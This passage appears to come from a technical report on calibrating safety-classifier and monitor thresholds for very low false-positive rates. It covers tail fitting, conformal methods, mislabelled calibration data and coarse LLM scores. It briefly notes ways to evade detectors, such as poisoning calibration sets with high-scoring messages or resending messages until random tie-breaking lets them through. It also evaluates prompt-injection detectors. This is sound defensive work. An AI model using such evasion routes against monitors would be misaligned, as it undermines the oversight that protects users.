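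With the cut at the 99th percentile and a target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, k/(nα) is 1,000. The table shows the correct threshold for three values of the shape parameter ξ, and what happens if an operator assumes ξ = 0 and so always sets the threshold 6.9β above the cut.

| True shape ξ | Correct distance above the cut | True FPR if the operator assumes ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.0β | 1 in 12.5 million |
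| 0 | 6.9β | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.0β | 1 in 19,000 |

In the last row, the detector raises about five times as many false alarms as the target allows. In the first row, it raises hardly any, but it misses harmful messages that a lower threshold would have caught.

Ten thousand examples are too few to distinguish these rows. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from k excesses is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or about 0.1 for the 100 excesses above the 99th percentile. When I include the error in β and apply the usual large-sample formulas to an exponential tail, the true FPR typically differs from the target by a factor of about six in either direction.

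A cut at the 95th percentile gives 500 excesses and reduces the factor to just under four, if the exponential shape holds that far down. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 excesses, the factor drops below two, but with that many examples the conformal method can set a threshold for this target without any assumption about the tail.

### The same detector on two scales

The extrapolated threshold depends on the scale of the scores as well as on sampling error. Suppose a detector's harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and the operator knows their average excess above the 99th percentile exactly. That average, 0.34, is β for an exponential tail. Extrapolating to an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a threshold of 4.67, but the true FPR there is about 1.5 in a million, a seventh of the target. The correct threshold is 4.26. For harmful scores with mean 4, using 4.67 instead lowers the detection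 rate from 40% to 25%.

Replacing every score s with e^s leaves the detector's ranking of messages unchanged but makes the scores of harmless messages log-normal. The same calculation then gives a threshold equivalent to 3.80 on the old scale, and the true FPR is about 7 in 100,000, seven times the target. A threshold set at an order statistic would flag the same messages on both scales.

Both distributions have ξ = 0 in the limit, but in practice the exponential assumption produces errors in opposite directions for the two. Fitting ξ would remove most of both errors, since the fitted value would be around −0.1 for the normal scores and 0.2 for the log-normal ones, but it would bring back the sampling error in ξ. A function that squashes a detector's output to between 0 and 1 also changes the shape of the tail, so an operator should choose the scale before looking at the resulting thresholds.

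### Extreme conformal prediction

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) combines a fitted tail with the conformal method and applies the result to forecasting. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the ordinary conformal method returns an infinitely wide interval, which is the forecasting equivalent of a detector that can flag nothing.

Their remedy is to fit a generalized Pareto tail to the calibration scores and use a cautious upper bound in place of the fitted threshold. Let q be the score that a share α₁ of future scores exceeds, and let U be an upper bound on q that holds with probability at least 1 − α₂. If U is at least q, a new score stays below U with probability at least 1 − α₁. The overall probability of staying below U is therefore at least

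(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂),

and the operator chooses the two numbers so that this product is at least 1 − α. Setting both to α/2 is enough.

For a detector with a target FPR of 1 in 100,000, that means a 99.9995% confidence bound on the score that 1 in 200,000 harmless messages exceeds. The confidence must be this high because the proof allows for an FPR of 100% whenever the bound fails. A calibration-conditional guarantee has a much weaker requirement. If U is a valid 95% upper bound on the score that 1 in 100,000 harmless messages exceeds, the FPR is at most 1 in 100,000 with probability at least 95%.

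Both versions need a valid confidence bound, and the usual bounds rely on the fitted tail. Pasche and colleagues tested several in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and target error rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, with the tail fitted to scores above the 95th percentile. Thresholds taken directly from the fitted tail were often too low when the calibration set was small or the target strict. Bounds based on the profile likelihood, which allow for more uncertainty above the estimate than below it, met the target on average in every setting except for a slight shortfall at 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 examples and a neural network as the forecasting model. At less extreme targets, these bounds were too cautious. With 1,000 examples, only 50 scores were available to fit the tail, and the computation failed in up to 85% of runs at the strictest target.

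They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of daily data and testing on another 38 years. At a target of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary method gave infinite intervals, while theirs gave finite ones that met the target with every forecasting model they tried. But a method exactly on target would be expected to produce only 1.4 exceedances in the 38 test years. Even if there were none, the exact binomial upper bound on the rate would be about 2 in 10,000, and that bound assumes independent days, whereas river flows on successive days are dependent.

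### Extreme binary classification

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, apply extreme value theory directly to classifiers. They limit missed positives, such as cancer patients whom a screening rule wrongly clears. To limit false alarms instead, an operator has to swap the classes, treating harmless messages as the positives. Here, the protected class is the one whose errors the method limits, and N is the number of examples from it. The aim is to make the error rate on that class shrink faster than 1/N while still recognizing as many members of the other class as possible.

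For a single feature or score, the method starts at the highest value in the protected class and adds a margin:

1. A permutation test checks whether the highest value in the other class exceeds the highest in the protected class by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the method ignores the feature.
2. A second test decides between ξ = 0 and ξ < 0. The method assumes that ξ is not positive, because a heavy tail might need a margin so wide that the classifier recognizes nothing.
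3. If ξ = 0, the method takes the K highest values, with K close to √N, and computes their average excess b over the next value down. The margin is b × ln(1/(1 − Q)), where the user sets Q. The suggested value makes 1 − Q equal to 1/(K ln K).
4. If ξ < 0, the method estimates the highest possible value and puts the threshold there.

It treats low values in the same way. When there are several features, it sets limits for each one and assigns an item to the other class if any feature falls outside its limits. The features' error rates can add up, and Gruffaz and colleagues chose not to correct for this.

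The suggested margin is not set to achieve a particular false-positive rate. With 10,000 harmless examples, it puts the threshold 6.1b above the highest score. For the normally distributed scores above, that threshold is near 5.9, where the detector catches about 3% of harmful messages with mean 4, compared with 56% at the highest calibration score. An operator with a target of 1 in 100,000 could instead use Q = 0.9, which gives a margin of about 2.3b. A threshold at the highest of 10,000 scores has an average FPR of about 1 in 10,000, and under an exponential tail, adding 2.3b divides that rate by ten.

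### What the theorem requires

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the error rate on the protected class is at most

ε(N) × 4 × [1 + √(ln(2/δ₁)/2)]²,

where ε(N) shrinks faster than 1/N. For δ₁ = 5%, the factor after ε(N) is about 22. The theorem gives no value of ε(N) for any particular N, so an operator with 10,000 examples cannot turn it into a numerical bound.

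It also depends on three assumptions. The tail must be light (ξ ≤ 0). With probability at least 1 − δ₂, the margin must be wide enough that the share of the generalized Pareto tail beyond it shrinks faster than 1/K. The true tail must approach the generalized Pareto shape fast enough that the gap between them becomes negligible relative to the share of scores above the cut.

Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that log-normal tails violate the third assumption, and they call their analysis an "optimistic scenario". Normal tails also violate it, because their distance from the exponential shape shrinks only like 1/u², while the share of scores above u falls much faster. The assumptions are hard or impossible to verify in practice, and the paper presents the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

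### Results against the umbrella algorithm

In simulations with exponential and almost exponential tails, which suit the method, the error rate was consistent with 1/(N ln N) for N between 25 and 500, provided that Q was at least 0.9. For N = 500, that rate is about 1 in 3,100.

The four main data sets were real:

- Credit has 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent.
- Corruption has 303,036 records on Brazilian public employees, with 428 cases of corruption.
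- ScreenCervical has 858 patients from a hospital in Caracas.
- ScreenX has 117 patients from an unnamed cancer-screening trial.

The protected class was the cases of fraud, corruption or disease. Each method's score was the number of other cases it correctly cleared, divided by the larger of 0.1 and the number of protected cases it missed. The table gives averages over ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, with standard deviations in brackets. The fixed variant sets limits on each feature with Q = 0.95.

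| Data set | Best extreme-value variant | Fixed variant | Best umbrella classifier | Highest and lowest values, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25,359 (7,006) | 13,115 (9,164) | 22,249 (11,460) | 6,470 (289) |
| Corruption | 8,634 (2,392) | 7,741 (2,143) | 1,918 (1,446) | 1,221 (473) |
| ScreenCervical | 39 (14) | 32 (9) | 37 (18) | 65 (17) |
| ScreenX | 36 (21) | 36 (21) | 13 (9) | 8 (1) |

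The new method clearly beat the umbrella algorithm on Corruption and probably did on ScreenX. On Credit and ScreenCervical the differences are within the noise, and on ScreenCervical the simple range with no margin did best. The Credit result also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The umbrella algorithm missed 0.7 frauds per fold, compared with 0.2 for the best extreme-value variant, but it cleared 12,196 legitimate transactions, compared with 4,919.

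The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which used all the training data to set its limits, while the umbrella algorithm used a fifth, or about 68 protected cases on Corruption. The error rates are also far from those of a safety classifier. On Corruption, the fixed variant missed roughly 1 protected case in 1,000 after training on about 340, so the experiment tested extrapolation to about a third of 1/340. A target of 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 examples requires extrapolating further, to a tenth of 1/10,000.

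### Assuming a normal distribution

Tong, Xia and colleagues avoid the umbrella algorithm's minimum sample size by assuming that the whole score distribution is normal, which is a stronger assumption than that its tail has a regular shape. Their example is a lung-cancer data set with 31 patients in the class to protect. The umbrella algorithm would need to hold out 59 patients from that class for α and δ of 5%.

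If the features of harmless items follow a multivariate normal distribution, any weighted sum of them is normal too. The ideal threshold for such a score is

mean + z × standard deviation,

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, or 4.26 for 1 in 100,000. Inserting the sample estimates would not control the FPR with high probability, so they replace both quantities with upper bounds. The bound on the mean comes from the t-distribution. The bound on the standard deviation comes from the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which measures the spread in the most variable direction, and it includes a correction for the number of features. With one feature for every four training examples, the main part of that correction already doubles the standard deviation. The resulting threshold keeps the FPR at or below α with probability close to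 1 − δ, given a large enough training sample. How large is impossible to check, although their simulations suggest that moderate samples are often enough.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed becomes much riskier as the target FPR falls. Suppose the scores follow a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution except in the tails, and the operator knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. A normal threshold for a target of 5% then has a true FPR of 4.8%, but for a target of 1 in 100,000, the true FPR is about 38 in 100,000. Testing the method at 5%, the level used in most published experiments, would not reveal the much larger error at low targets.

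### An operating point or a guarantee

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, discuss the same technique for alarms on vehicles and other machines. They call a threshold from a generalized Pareto fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They add that validating such a threshold requires accounting for the choice of cut, dependence in the data, the quality of the fit, uncertainty in the parameters and any change between calibration and deployment.

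With 10,000 harmless examples and a target of 1 in 100,000, a method that makes no assumptions about the tail can guarantee the target only by flagging nothing. A fitted threshold is therefore a reasonable choice for a service that needs a detector, but the fitted rate is not a guarantee. A large service can often avoid extrapolating by collecting 300,000 harmless messages. Fitting the tail is more useful for a new product, a rarely used language or a customer with little traffic.

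Such an operator can keep a weaker guarantee alongside the fitted estimate by using the fitted threshold or the highest calibration score, whichever is higher. Raising a threshold never raises the FPR, so the guarantee for the highest calibration score also holds for any threshold above it. With 10,000 independent examples, that guarantee is an FPR of at most 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the tail, but the claim of 1 in 100,000 still depends on the fit.

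Live traffic can then test that claim. At 10 million messages a day, a detector that meets its target raises about 100 false alarms daily, and reviewers would notice within a day if it raised 500. At 1,000 messages a day, supporting the same claim with 95% confidence would take about 300 days without a false alarm.

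## What do mislabelled examples and coarse scores do?

At a very low target rate, a few mislabelled examples can make a threshold much too high. Suppose an operator has 100,000 calibration messages and a target of 1 in 10,000. The conformal threshold is then the tenth-highest score, and the Neyman–Pearson threshold for δ = 5% is the fifth-highest. If 20 harmful messages are mislabelled as harmless and outscore everything else in the set, both thresholds are scores of harmful messages. A new harmful message of the same kind exceeds the tenth-highest of those 20 scores with probability 10/21, or 48%, and the fifth-highest with probability 24%. Even a detector that separates harmful from harmless messages perfectly would therefore miss more than half of the harmful ones, although 99.98% of the labels are correct.

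The damage depends on how the share of harmful examples, ε, compares with α. In a large calibration set, a conformal threshold leaves a share α of all the examples above it, so

ε × d + (1 − ε) × f = α,

where d is the detection rate and f the FPR, as before. Since f cannot be negative, d is at most α/ε. With ε = 20 in 100,000 and α = 1 in 10,000, no detector can catch more than half of the harm. The table applies the equation to the detector from the earlier examples, whose harmful scores have mean 4, with the same ε throughout.

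| Target α | Detection rate, clean data | Detection rate, contaminated data | Share of the permitted FPR used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 43% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Testing at a target false-positive rate of 1% would not reveal the problem. Random traffic with 1 harmful message in 100,000 is clean enough for a target of 1 in 10,000. Calibration sets from suspicious sources, such as messages that a first filter escalated and a reviewer then cleared, are more likely to contain too many harmful examples.

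### Too strict or too loose

Contamination usually makes a threshold too strict, as in these examples. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out when this happens. For a calibration set with n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful examples, their bound on the conformal method's average FPR is equivalent to

FPR ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (h − α),

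where h is the expected share of the harmful calibration examples that score above the threshold. If h is greater than α, the FPR stays below its target. At a target of 1 in 10,000, this only requires that more than 1 in 10,000 of the mislabelled messages score above the threshold.

If h is smaller than α, the FPR can exceed the target, because low-scoring harmful examples enlarge the calibration set without adding high scores. Even if none of the harmful examples score above the threshold, though, the bound rises only to α × [1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)]. Twenty such examples in 100,000 raise it by 0.02%, and a set that is 5% harmful raises it by about 5%. An attacker who can plant messages in the calibration set could therefore disable the detector with 20 high-scoring ones, but doubling the FPR would take about as many low-scoring ones as there are genuine messages.

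*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for particle physics, where the reference data can contain traces of the signal. It assumes that signal events are at least as likely as background events to score above any given threshold. Replacing a background event with a signal event can then be treated as raising a score, so every p-value either stays the same or rises. Because this is true for each calibration set and not just on average, the Neyman–Pearson guarantee also holds.

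### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows roughly how many labels are wrong, it can lower the threshold to compensate. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) adapts the umbrella algorithm to do this. The method assumes that items labelled harmless are more likely to be harmless than items labelled harmful. It also assumes that labelling errors occur at random within each class, so that harmful items mislabelled as harmless resemble other harmful items.

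Call the share of items labelled harmless that a threshold flags its apparent FPR. Under this model,

apparent FPR = m₀ × f + (1 − m₀) × d,

flag rate among items labelled harmful = m₁ × f + (1 − m₁) × d.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (m₀ − m₁) × (d − f). The apparent FPR exceeds the true one by (1 − m₀) × (d − f), so

apparent FPR − f = [(1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁)] × (flag rate among items labelled harmful − apparent FPR).

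Everything on the right-hand side except m₀ and m₁ can be estimated from the mislabelled data. The algorithm splits the items labelled harmless into three parts: one to train the classifier, one to supply candidate thresholds and one to estimate this gap. For each candidate, it computes the exact binomial upper bound on the apparent FPR and subtracts the estimated gap. It then picks the lowest candidate whose result is at most α.

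The correction raised the average detection rate from 35% to 63% in one simulation with 2,000 items under each label, 10% of them mislabelled, and α and δ both set to 5%. The true FPR exceeded its target in 4.6% of runs with the correction and in none without it. On 4,601 real emails with artificially corrupted labels and a 10% FPR target, the correction cut the share of spam that a random forest missed from 15.2% to 12.0%.

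Yao and colleagues prove that the violation probability is at most δ plus terms that vanish as the samples grow. The proof assumes that the score density stays above some positive constant over the whole range of scores. Normal distributions do not satisfy this condition, although the method worked in simulations that used them.

The proof also requires that the operator not overestimate the labelling errors. The next table shows a simulation in which 5% of the labels were wrong in each group and the target violation probability was 10%.

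| Error rate assumed | Violations, 200 items per label | Violations, 2,000 items per label | Detection rate, 2,000 items per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 83% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 80% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 77% |
| 0% (no correction) | 0.3% | 0% | 73% |

Overestimating the mislabelling rate does more harm as the amount of data grows, because the threshold converges to the wrong value. Estimates that were right on average still led to violations of the false-positive limit in about 20% of runs, because they were too high about half the time. When a standard method was used to estimate the rates from the data, violations reached 96% in one setting. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on experts to supply deliberately low estimates.

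All of these tests used targets of 5% or 10%. At a target of 1 in 10,000, the operator has to know the labelling error rate far more precisely. If the set of 100,000 contains 20 harmful messages and the operator assumes 30, the true FPR for the detector in the first table is about 1.7 in 10,000. An expert is unlikely to know a labelling error rate to within 1 in 10,000, and anyone who examined the highest-scoring messages to measure that rate could correct their labels instead.

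### Relabelling the highest scores

Bashari and colleagues propose this in a method called Label-Trim, in which people annotate the m highest-scoring calibration examples and only those that turn out to be outliers are removed. They tested it on six image data sets, with 3,000 calibration images and 50 annotations. The table gives averages for a target of 1% when 3% of the calibration images were outliers.

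| Treatment of the calibration set | FPR | Detection rate, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Every outlier removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| Highest 3% of scores removed without annotation | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Only 50 random images kept, outliers removed | 0% | 0 |

Annotating 50 images recovered almost all of the lost detections, although at least 40 outliers remained in the set. Using the same annotations to build a small clean set did not help, because 50 images are too few for a target false-positive rate of 1%.

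The theorem behind Label-Trim covers at most α(n + 1) annotations. For 100,000 examples and a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, that is ten, too few to remove 20 harmful messages. The experiment above also exceeded its limit of 30, without visible harm. In the running example, reviewers could work down from the highest score until they had confirmed about ten harmless messages, which would take at most about 30 reviews. If they made no mistakes, the scores above the threshold would be the same as in a clean set.

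Mistakes are dangerous here because deleting a high score can only lower the threshold. Removing the 20 highest scores from a set of 100,000 that was clean to begin with makes the thirtieth-highest score the conformal threshold, which triples the average FPR. Reviewers do less damage than blind deletion, but suppose they wrongly delete a fraction r of the harmless messages they see. The tenth harmless message they keep was then, on average, number 10/(1 − r) in the original ranking, and the mean FPR becomes

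α / (1 − r).

If r is 20%, the FPR is 25% over target, and if r is 50%, it is twice the target. For the Neyman–Pearson threshold, wrongly deleting two messages raises the probability of exceeding the target from 2.9% to 13%. Bashari and colleagues assume that the annotations are correct, so their results do not cover this risk. Wrong deletions are a real risk because the highest-scoring harmless messages, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose, are often the hardest to judge.

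Reviewing the whole set with the same error rate at every score would not have this effect, because it would delete harmless messages evenly and leave the shape of their score distribution unchanged. If that is too expensive, a second reviewer can check every proposed deletion. If two reviewers each wrongly condemn 20% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, both condemn only 4%, and the FPR is about 4% over target.

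Reviews of live traffic may not expose the problem. If reviewers apply the same mistaken standard to flagged messages, they will count some false alarms as correct flags, so the measured FPR can look right while the detector flags too many innocent users.

### When many messages share a score

Even with perfect labels, a detector that gives many messages the same score has to flag all of them or none, because a threshold can only fall between different scores. Bista and colleagues studied this problem with 39,935 public emails, which they split into 26,202 for training, 3,742 for validation, 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration and 7,991 for testing. The emails to be caught were 29% phishing and 71% ordinary spam.

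They compared three scorers. BERT, the fine-tuned filter from the earlier sections, produced 1,176 distinct scores. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are general-purpose models that they prompted for the probability of phishing. Claude produced only 11 distinct scores, such as 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, and GPT-4o produced 10.

For each scorer, they set thresholds in four ways. The first tuned the threshold on the validation emails. The second used temperature scaling, which rescales the scores by a constant fitted to the validation data before a threshold is chosen. The third used isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with a fitted step function that never decreases. The fourth used the conformal method. Each cell shows the detection rate and the FPR on the test emails for a target FPR of 1%.

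| Scorer | Tuned threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% / 0.8% | 99.6% / 0.8% | 99.7% / 1.3% | 99.5% / 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% / 4.0% | 93.8% / 4.0% | 93.8% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% / 1.5% | 88.7% / 1.5% | 88.7% / 1.5% | 56.4% / 0.1% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for the two prompted models. Neither method can reorder scores or separate tied ones, so the choice of thresholds stayed the same.

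The conformal method cut Claude's FPR from 4.0% to 0.8%. The handling of ties is a likelier cause of the tuned threshold's overshoot than sampling error. A threshold with a true FPR of 4.0% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, far more than the 17 allowed under the 1% target. But if the 99th percentile of the validation scores falls inside a large group of equal scores, flagging everything at or above it flags the whole group. The conformal p-value avoids this by counting ties against flagging. A tuned threshold that flagged only scores strictly above the percentile would probably have done about as well as the conformal method.

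No choice of threshold can make up for coarse scores, however. The next table shows the detection rate with conformal thresholds at several targets.

| Target α | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 56.4% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

At a false-positive target of 0.1%, at most one of the 2,000 calibration emails can score above the threshold. For Claude, only a small group of emails at the top of the scale stayed above it, and that group included 4% of the phishing and spam. GPT-4o caught far less phishing and spam than Claude at 1% but far more at 0.1%, so a comparison at one target is a poor guide to results at another. At a target of 1 in 10,000, a scorer that gives its top score to 1 in 5,000 harmless messages cannot flag anything.

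BERT's advantage is probably smaller on real mail. A simple text classifier identified which of the public collections an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so BERT may have learned to recognize both the phishing and the collections.

### Splitting the ties

Bista and colleagues tested two ways of getting finer scores from GPT-4o. One was to run the model several times with some randomness in its answers and average the results. The other was to break ties at random. If G calibration emails score higher than a new email and E score the same, random tie-breaking gives the new email the p-value

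p = [G + U × (E + 1)] / (n + 1),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. All the results below are for conformal thresholds at a target of 1%.

| Scores from GPT-4o | Distinct scores | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run without randomness | 10 | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| One run with randomness | 33 | 28.5% | 0.5% |
| Average of three runs with randomness | 105 | 73.2% | 0.5% |
| One run without randomness, ties broken at random | 10 | 80.0% | 1.1% |

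Having a larger number of distinct scores does not help by itself, since a single random run gave 33 distinct scores but caught only half as much as the run without randomness. Averaging three runs did better than either but took three times the compute. The operator has to fix the number of runs and the settings before calibration and use the same procedure on live traffic.

Random tie-breaking caught the most, partly because it used the whole permitted FPR, while averaging used half. The 1.1% is within the normal variation around the target. But 17.2% of decisions depended on the random number, and two sets of random numbers gave different decisions on 7.0% of emails. An analyst could not reproduce such a decision, and an attacker could resend a blocked message until it got through. For Claude, random tie-breaking raised the detection rate only from 87.5% to 88.1%. Averaged scores can also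 change when an email is rescored, unless the operator stores them.

Computing U from a hash of the message would give identical messages identical decisions. The method would remain valid because the hash would become part of a fixed score, but an attacker could still get a new value of U by changing a comma.

If the operator has access to the model's internal numbers, the easiest remedy for coarse scores is to set the threshold on the unrounded logit, the unbounded number that a detector usually computes and then converts into a probability. Rounding that probability to two decimals turns every logit above about 5.3 into 1.00, and a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits does the same to logits above about 8.3. At very low target false-positive rates, the threshold may well lie in that region. Thresholding the logit keeps those messages distinct and makes decisions repeatable, with no extra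 computation.

For a prompted model, the equivalent is to compare the probabilities it assigns to answering "yes" and "no", instead of asking it to write a number. Bista and colleagues did not test this, and some commercial services return only the written answer. Finer scores improve detection only if they rank harmful messages above harmless ones within each tied group. If the extra digits are noise, they detect no better than random tie-breaking, although the decisions are repeatable.

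## How much harm does the detector still catch?

A guarantee on the false-positive rate implies nothing about the detection rate. Even a program that scored messages at random could meet every guarantee described so far.

A detector can also have an excellent AUROC, the usual measure, and still miss most of the harm at a low FPR. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with means 0 and 3, and both have standard deviation 1. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score is higher than a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.983. The table shows what the same detector catches.

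| False-positive rate | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 10% |

On the service with 10 million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, moving from the top row to the bottom row cuts false alarms from 100,000 to 100 a day. It also cuts the harmful messages caught from 75 to 10.

The AUROC does not show this because it averages the detection rate evenly over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Rates below 1 in 1,000 make up a thousandth of that range. If this detector caught nothing at those rates, its AUROC would fall only from 0.9831 to 0.9827. Another detector might score 90% of harmful messages above all harmless ones but be unable to tell the other 10% from harmless traffic. Its AUROC would be lower, at 0.95, yet it would catch 90% of harmful messages at an FPR of 1 in 100,000.

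*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case. A probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but with a threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the probe detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Part of the gap arises because the FPR was measured over cases of ten attempts each. An alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case, so the threshold had to be higher than for single attempts.

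### What to report instead

The useful figure is the detection rate at a stated FPR, with a confidence interval for each. To measure both, the operator sets the threshold on the calibration set, then counts false alarms on fresh harmless examples and detections on harmful ones. Reporting only the target FPR is not enough, because the actual FPR can be much higher. Guan and colleagues compared six monitors, all with AUROCs of at least 0.965. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, the monitors' actual FPRs ranged from 5.6% to 19%.

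Harmful test examples are usually scarce, so the confidence interval for the detection rate is wide. In Gao's test, one probe caught none of the 38 harmful cases, and the exact 95% binomial interval for its detection rate runs from 0% to 9%. Another probe caught two, giving an interval of 0.6% to 18%, so the test can't show which probe is better. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and therefore labelled the evidence insufficient. If the detector in the table caught 46 of 100 harmful examples, the interval would be 36% to 56%. If it caught 460 of 1,000, the interval would be 43% to 49%. These intervals assume that the examples are independent, which attacks written from one template are not.

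Setting the threshold from a sample of harmless examples adds uncertainty to the detection rate, and testing on more harmful examples doesn't remove it. With 10,000 harmless calibration examples and a conformal threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the same detector's true detection rate lies between 39% and 52% for nine in ten calibration sets. Two teams that calibrate identical detectors on different samples could therefore report detection rates 13 percentage points apart.

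A detection rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Meta reported that its PromptGuard detector caught 71% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured 12.8% at the same FPR on their own benchmark. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guards at an FPR of 1% are weakest on the requests that the protected model would answer, even though AUROC stays high for most of the guards.

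### How privacy research changed its measure

Researchers who study membership inference changed how they report results for the same reason. A membership-inference attack is used to infer whether a given example was in a model's training data, and its FPR is the share of examples outside that data that are wrongly classified as members. For years, researchers judged these attacks by AUROC or by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members.

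*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attack which reliably exposes a few people is a serious breach, while one that guesses slightly better than chance about everyone is useless. Yet an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone.

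They also tested a common attack that labels an example a member if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, its accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it detected no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which give the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as much room as the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. As a summary, they suggested the detection rate at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and noted that other areas of computer security already used this measure. Within two years, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" for it. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats it as the convention and reports the AUROC only for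 comparison with older work. It also adds the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen low FPR. Dividing the partial AUC by that FPR gives the average detection rate over the range. For the detector in the table, this average is about 36% for FPRs up to 1 in 1,000.

### Safety classifiers at 0.1% and below

Few results for safety classifiers at such rates have been published so far. Jacob and colleagues give some for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI application processes. They compared existing detectors with their own, PromptShield, which they fine-tuned from several language models. The last four columns each show detection rates at a different FPR.

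| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The best detector has an almost perfect AUROC but still misses a third of the attacks at an FPR of 0.1% and more than half at 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues point out that PromptGuard beats InjecGuard on AUROC but loses to it at low FPRs, although in their own figures PromptGuard is ahead again at 0.1%. The detection rate in the third row is 0% because no threshold below the maximum score brought the FPR down to 0.05%, a problem that coarse scores also cause.

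The results in the strictest columns are based on few false alarms. The test set had about 24,000 items, so even if all of them had been harmless, a 0.05% false-positive rate would mean only 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, which they say in retrospect was a mistake. The true FPRs are therefore uncertain by at least about a quarter in either direction, and the detection rates depend on them.

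### What improves detection at low rates

More calibration data helps by making the threshold less conservative, but only up to a limit. For the detector with mean 3 and a target of 1 in 1,000, the Neyman–Pearson rule with δ = 5% gives these detection rates at its average FPR:

| Harmless calibration examples | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2,995 (minimum) | 34% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 44% |
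| Unlimited | 46% |

Improving the score can raise detection beyond that limit. Raising the mean harmful score from 3 to 4 lifts the detection rate at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 from 46% to 82%. Gao's tests show both effects. A monitor for high-stakes requests had only 69 harmless calibration examples, so the threshold certified to keep its FPR at or below 5% gave a rate of 0.7% on the test data and caught 64% of high-stakes requests. More calibration data would probably have helped. For a monitor that predicted refusals, Gao moved more of the available data into calibration, but detection remained inadequate because the scores of the two classes overlapped too much.

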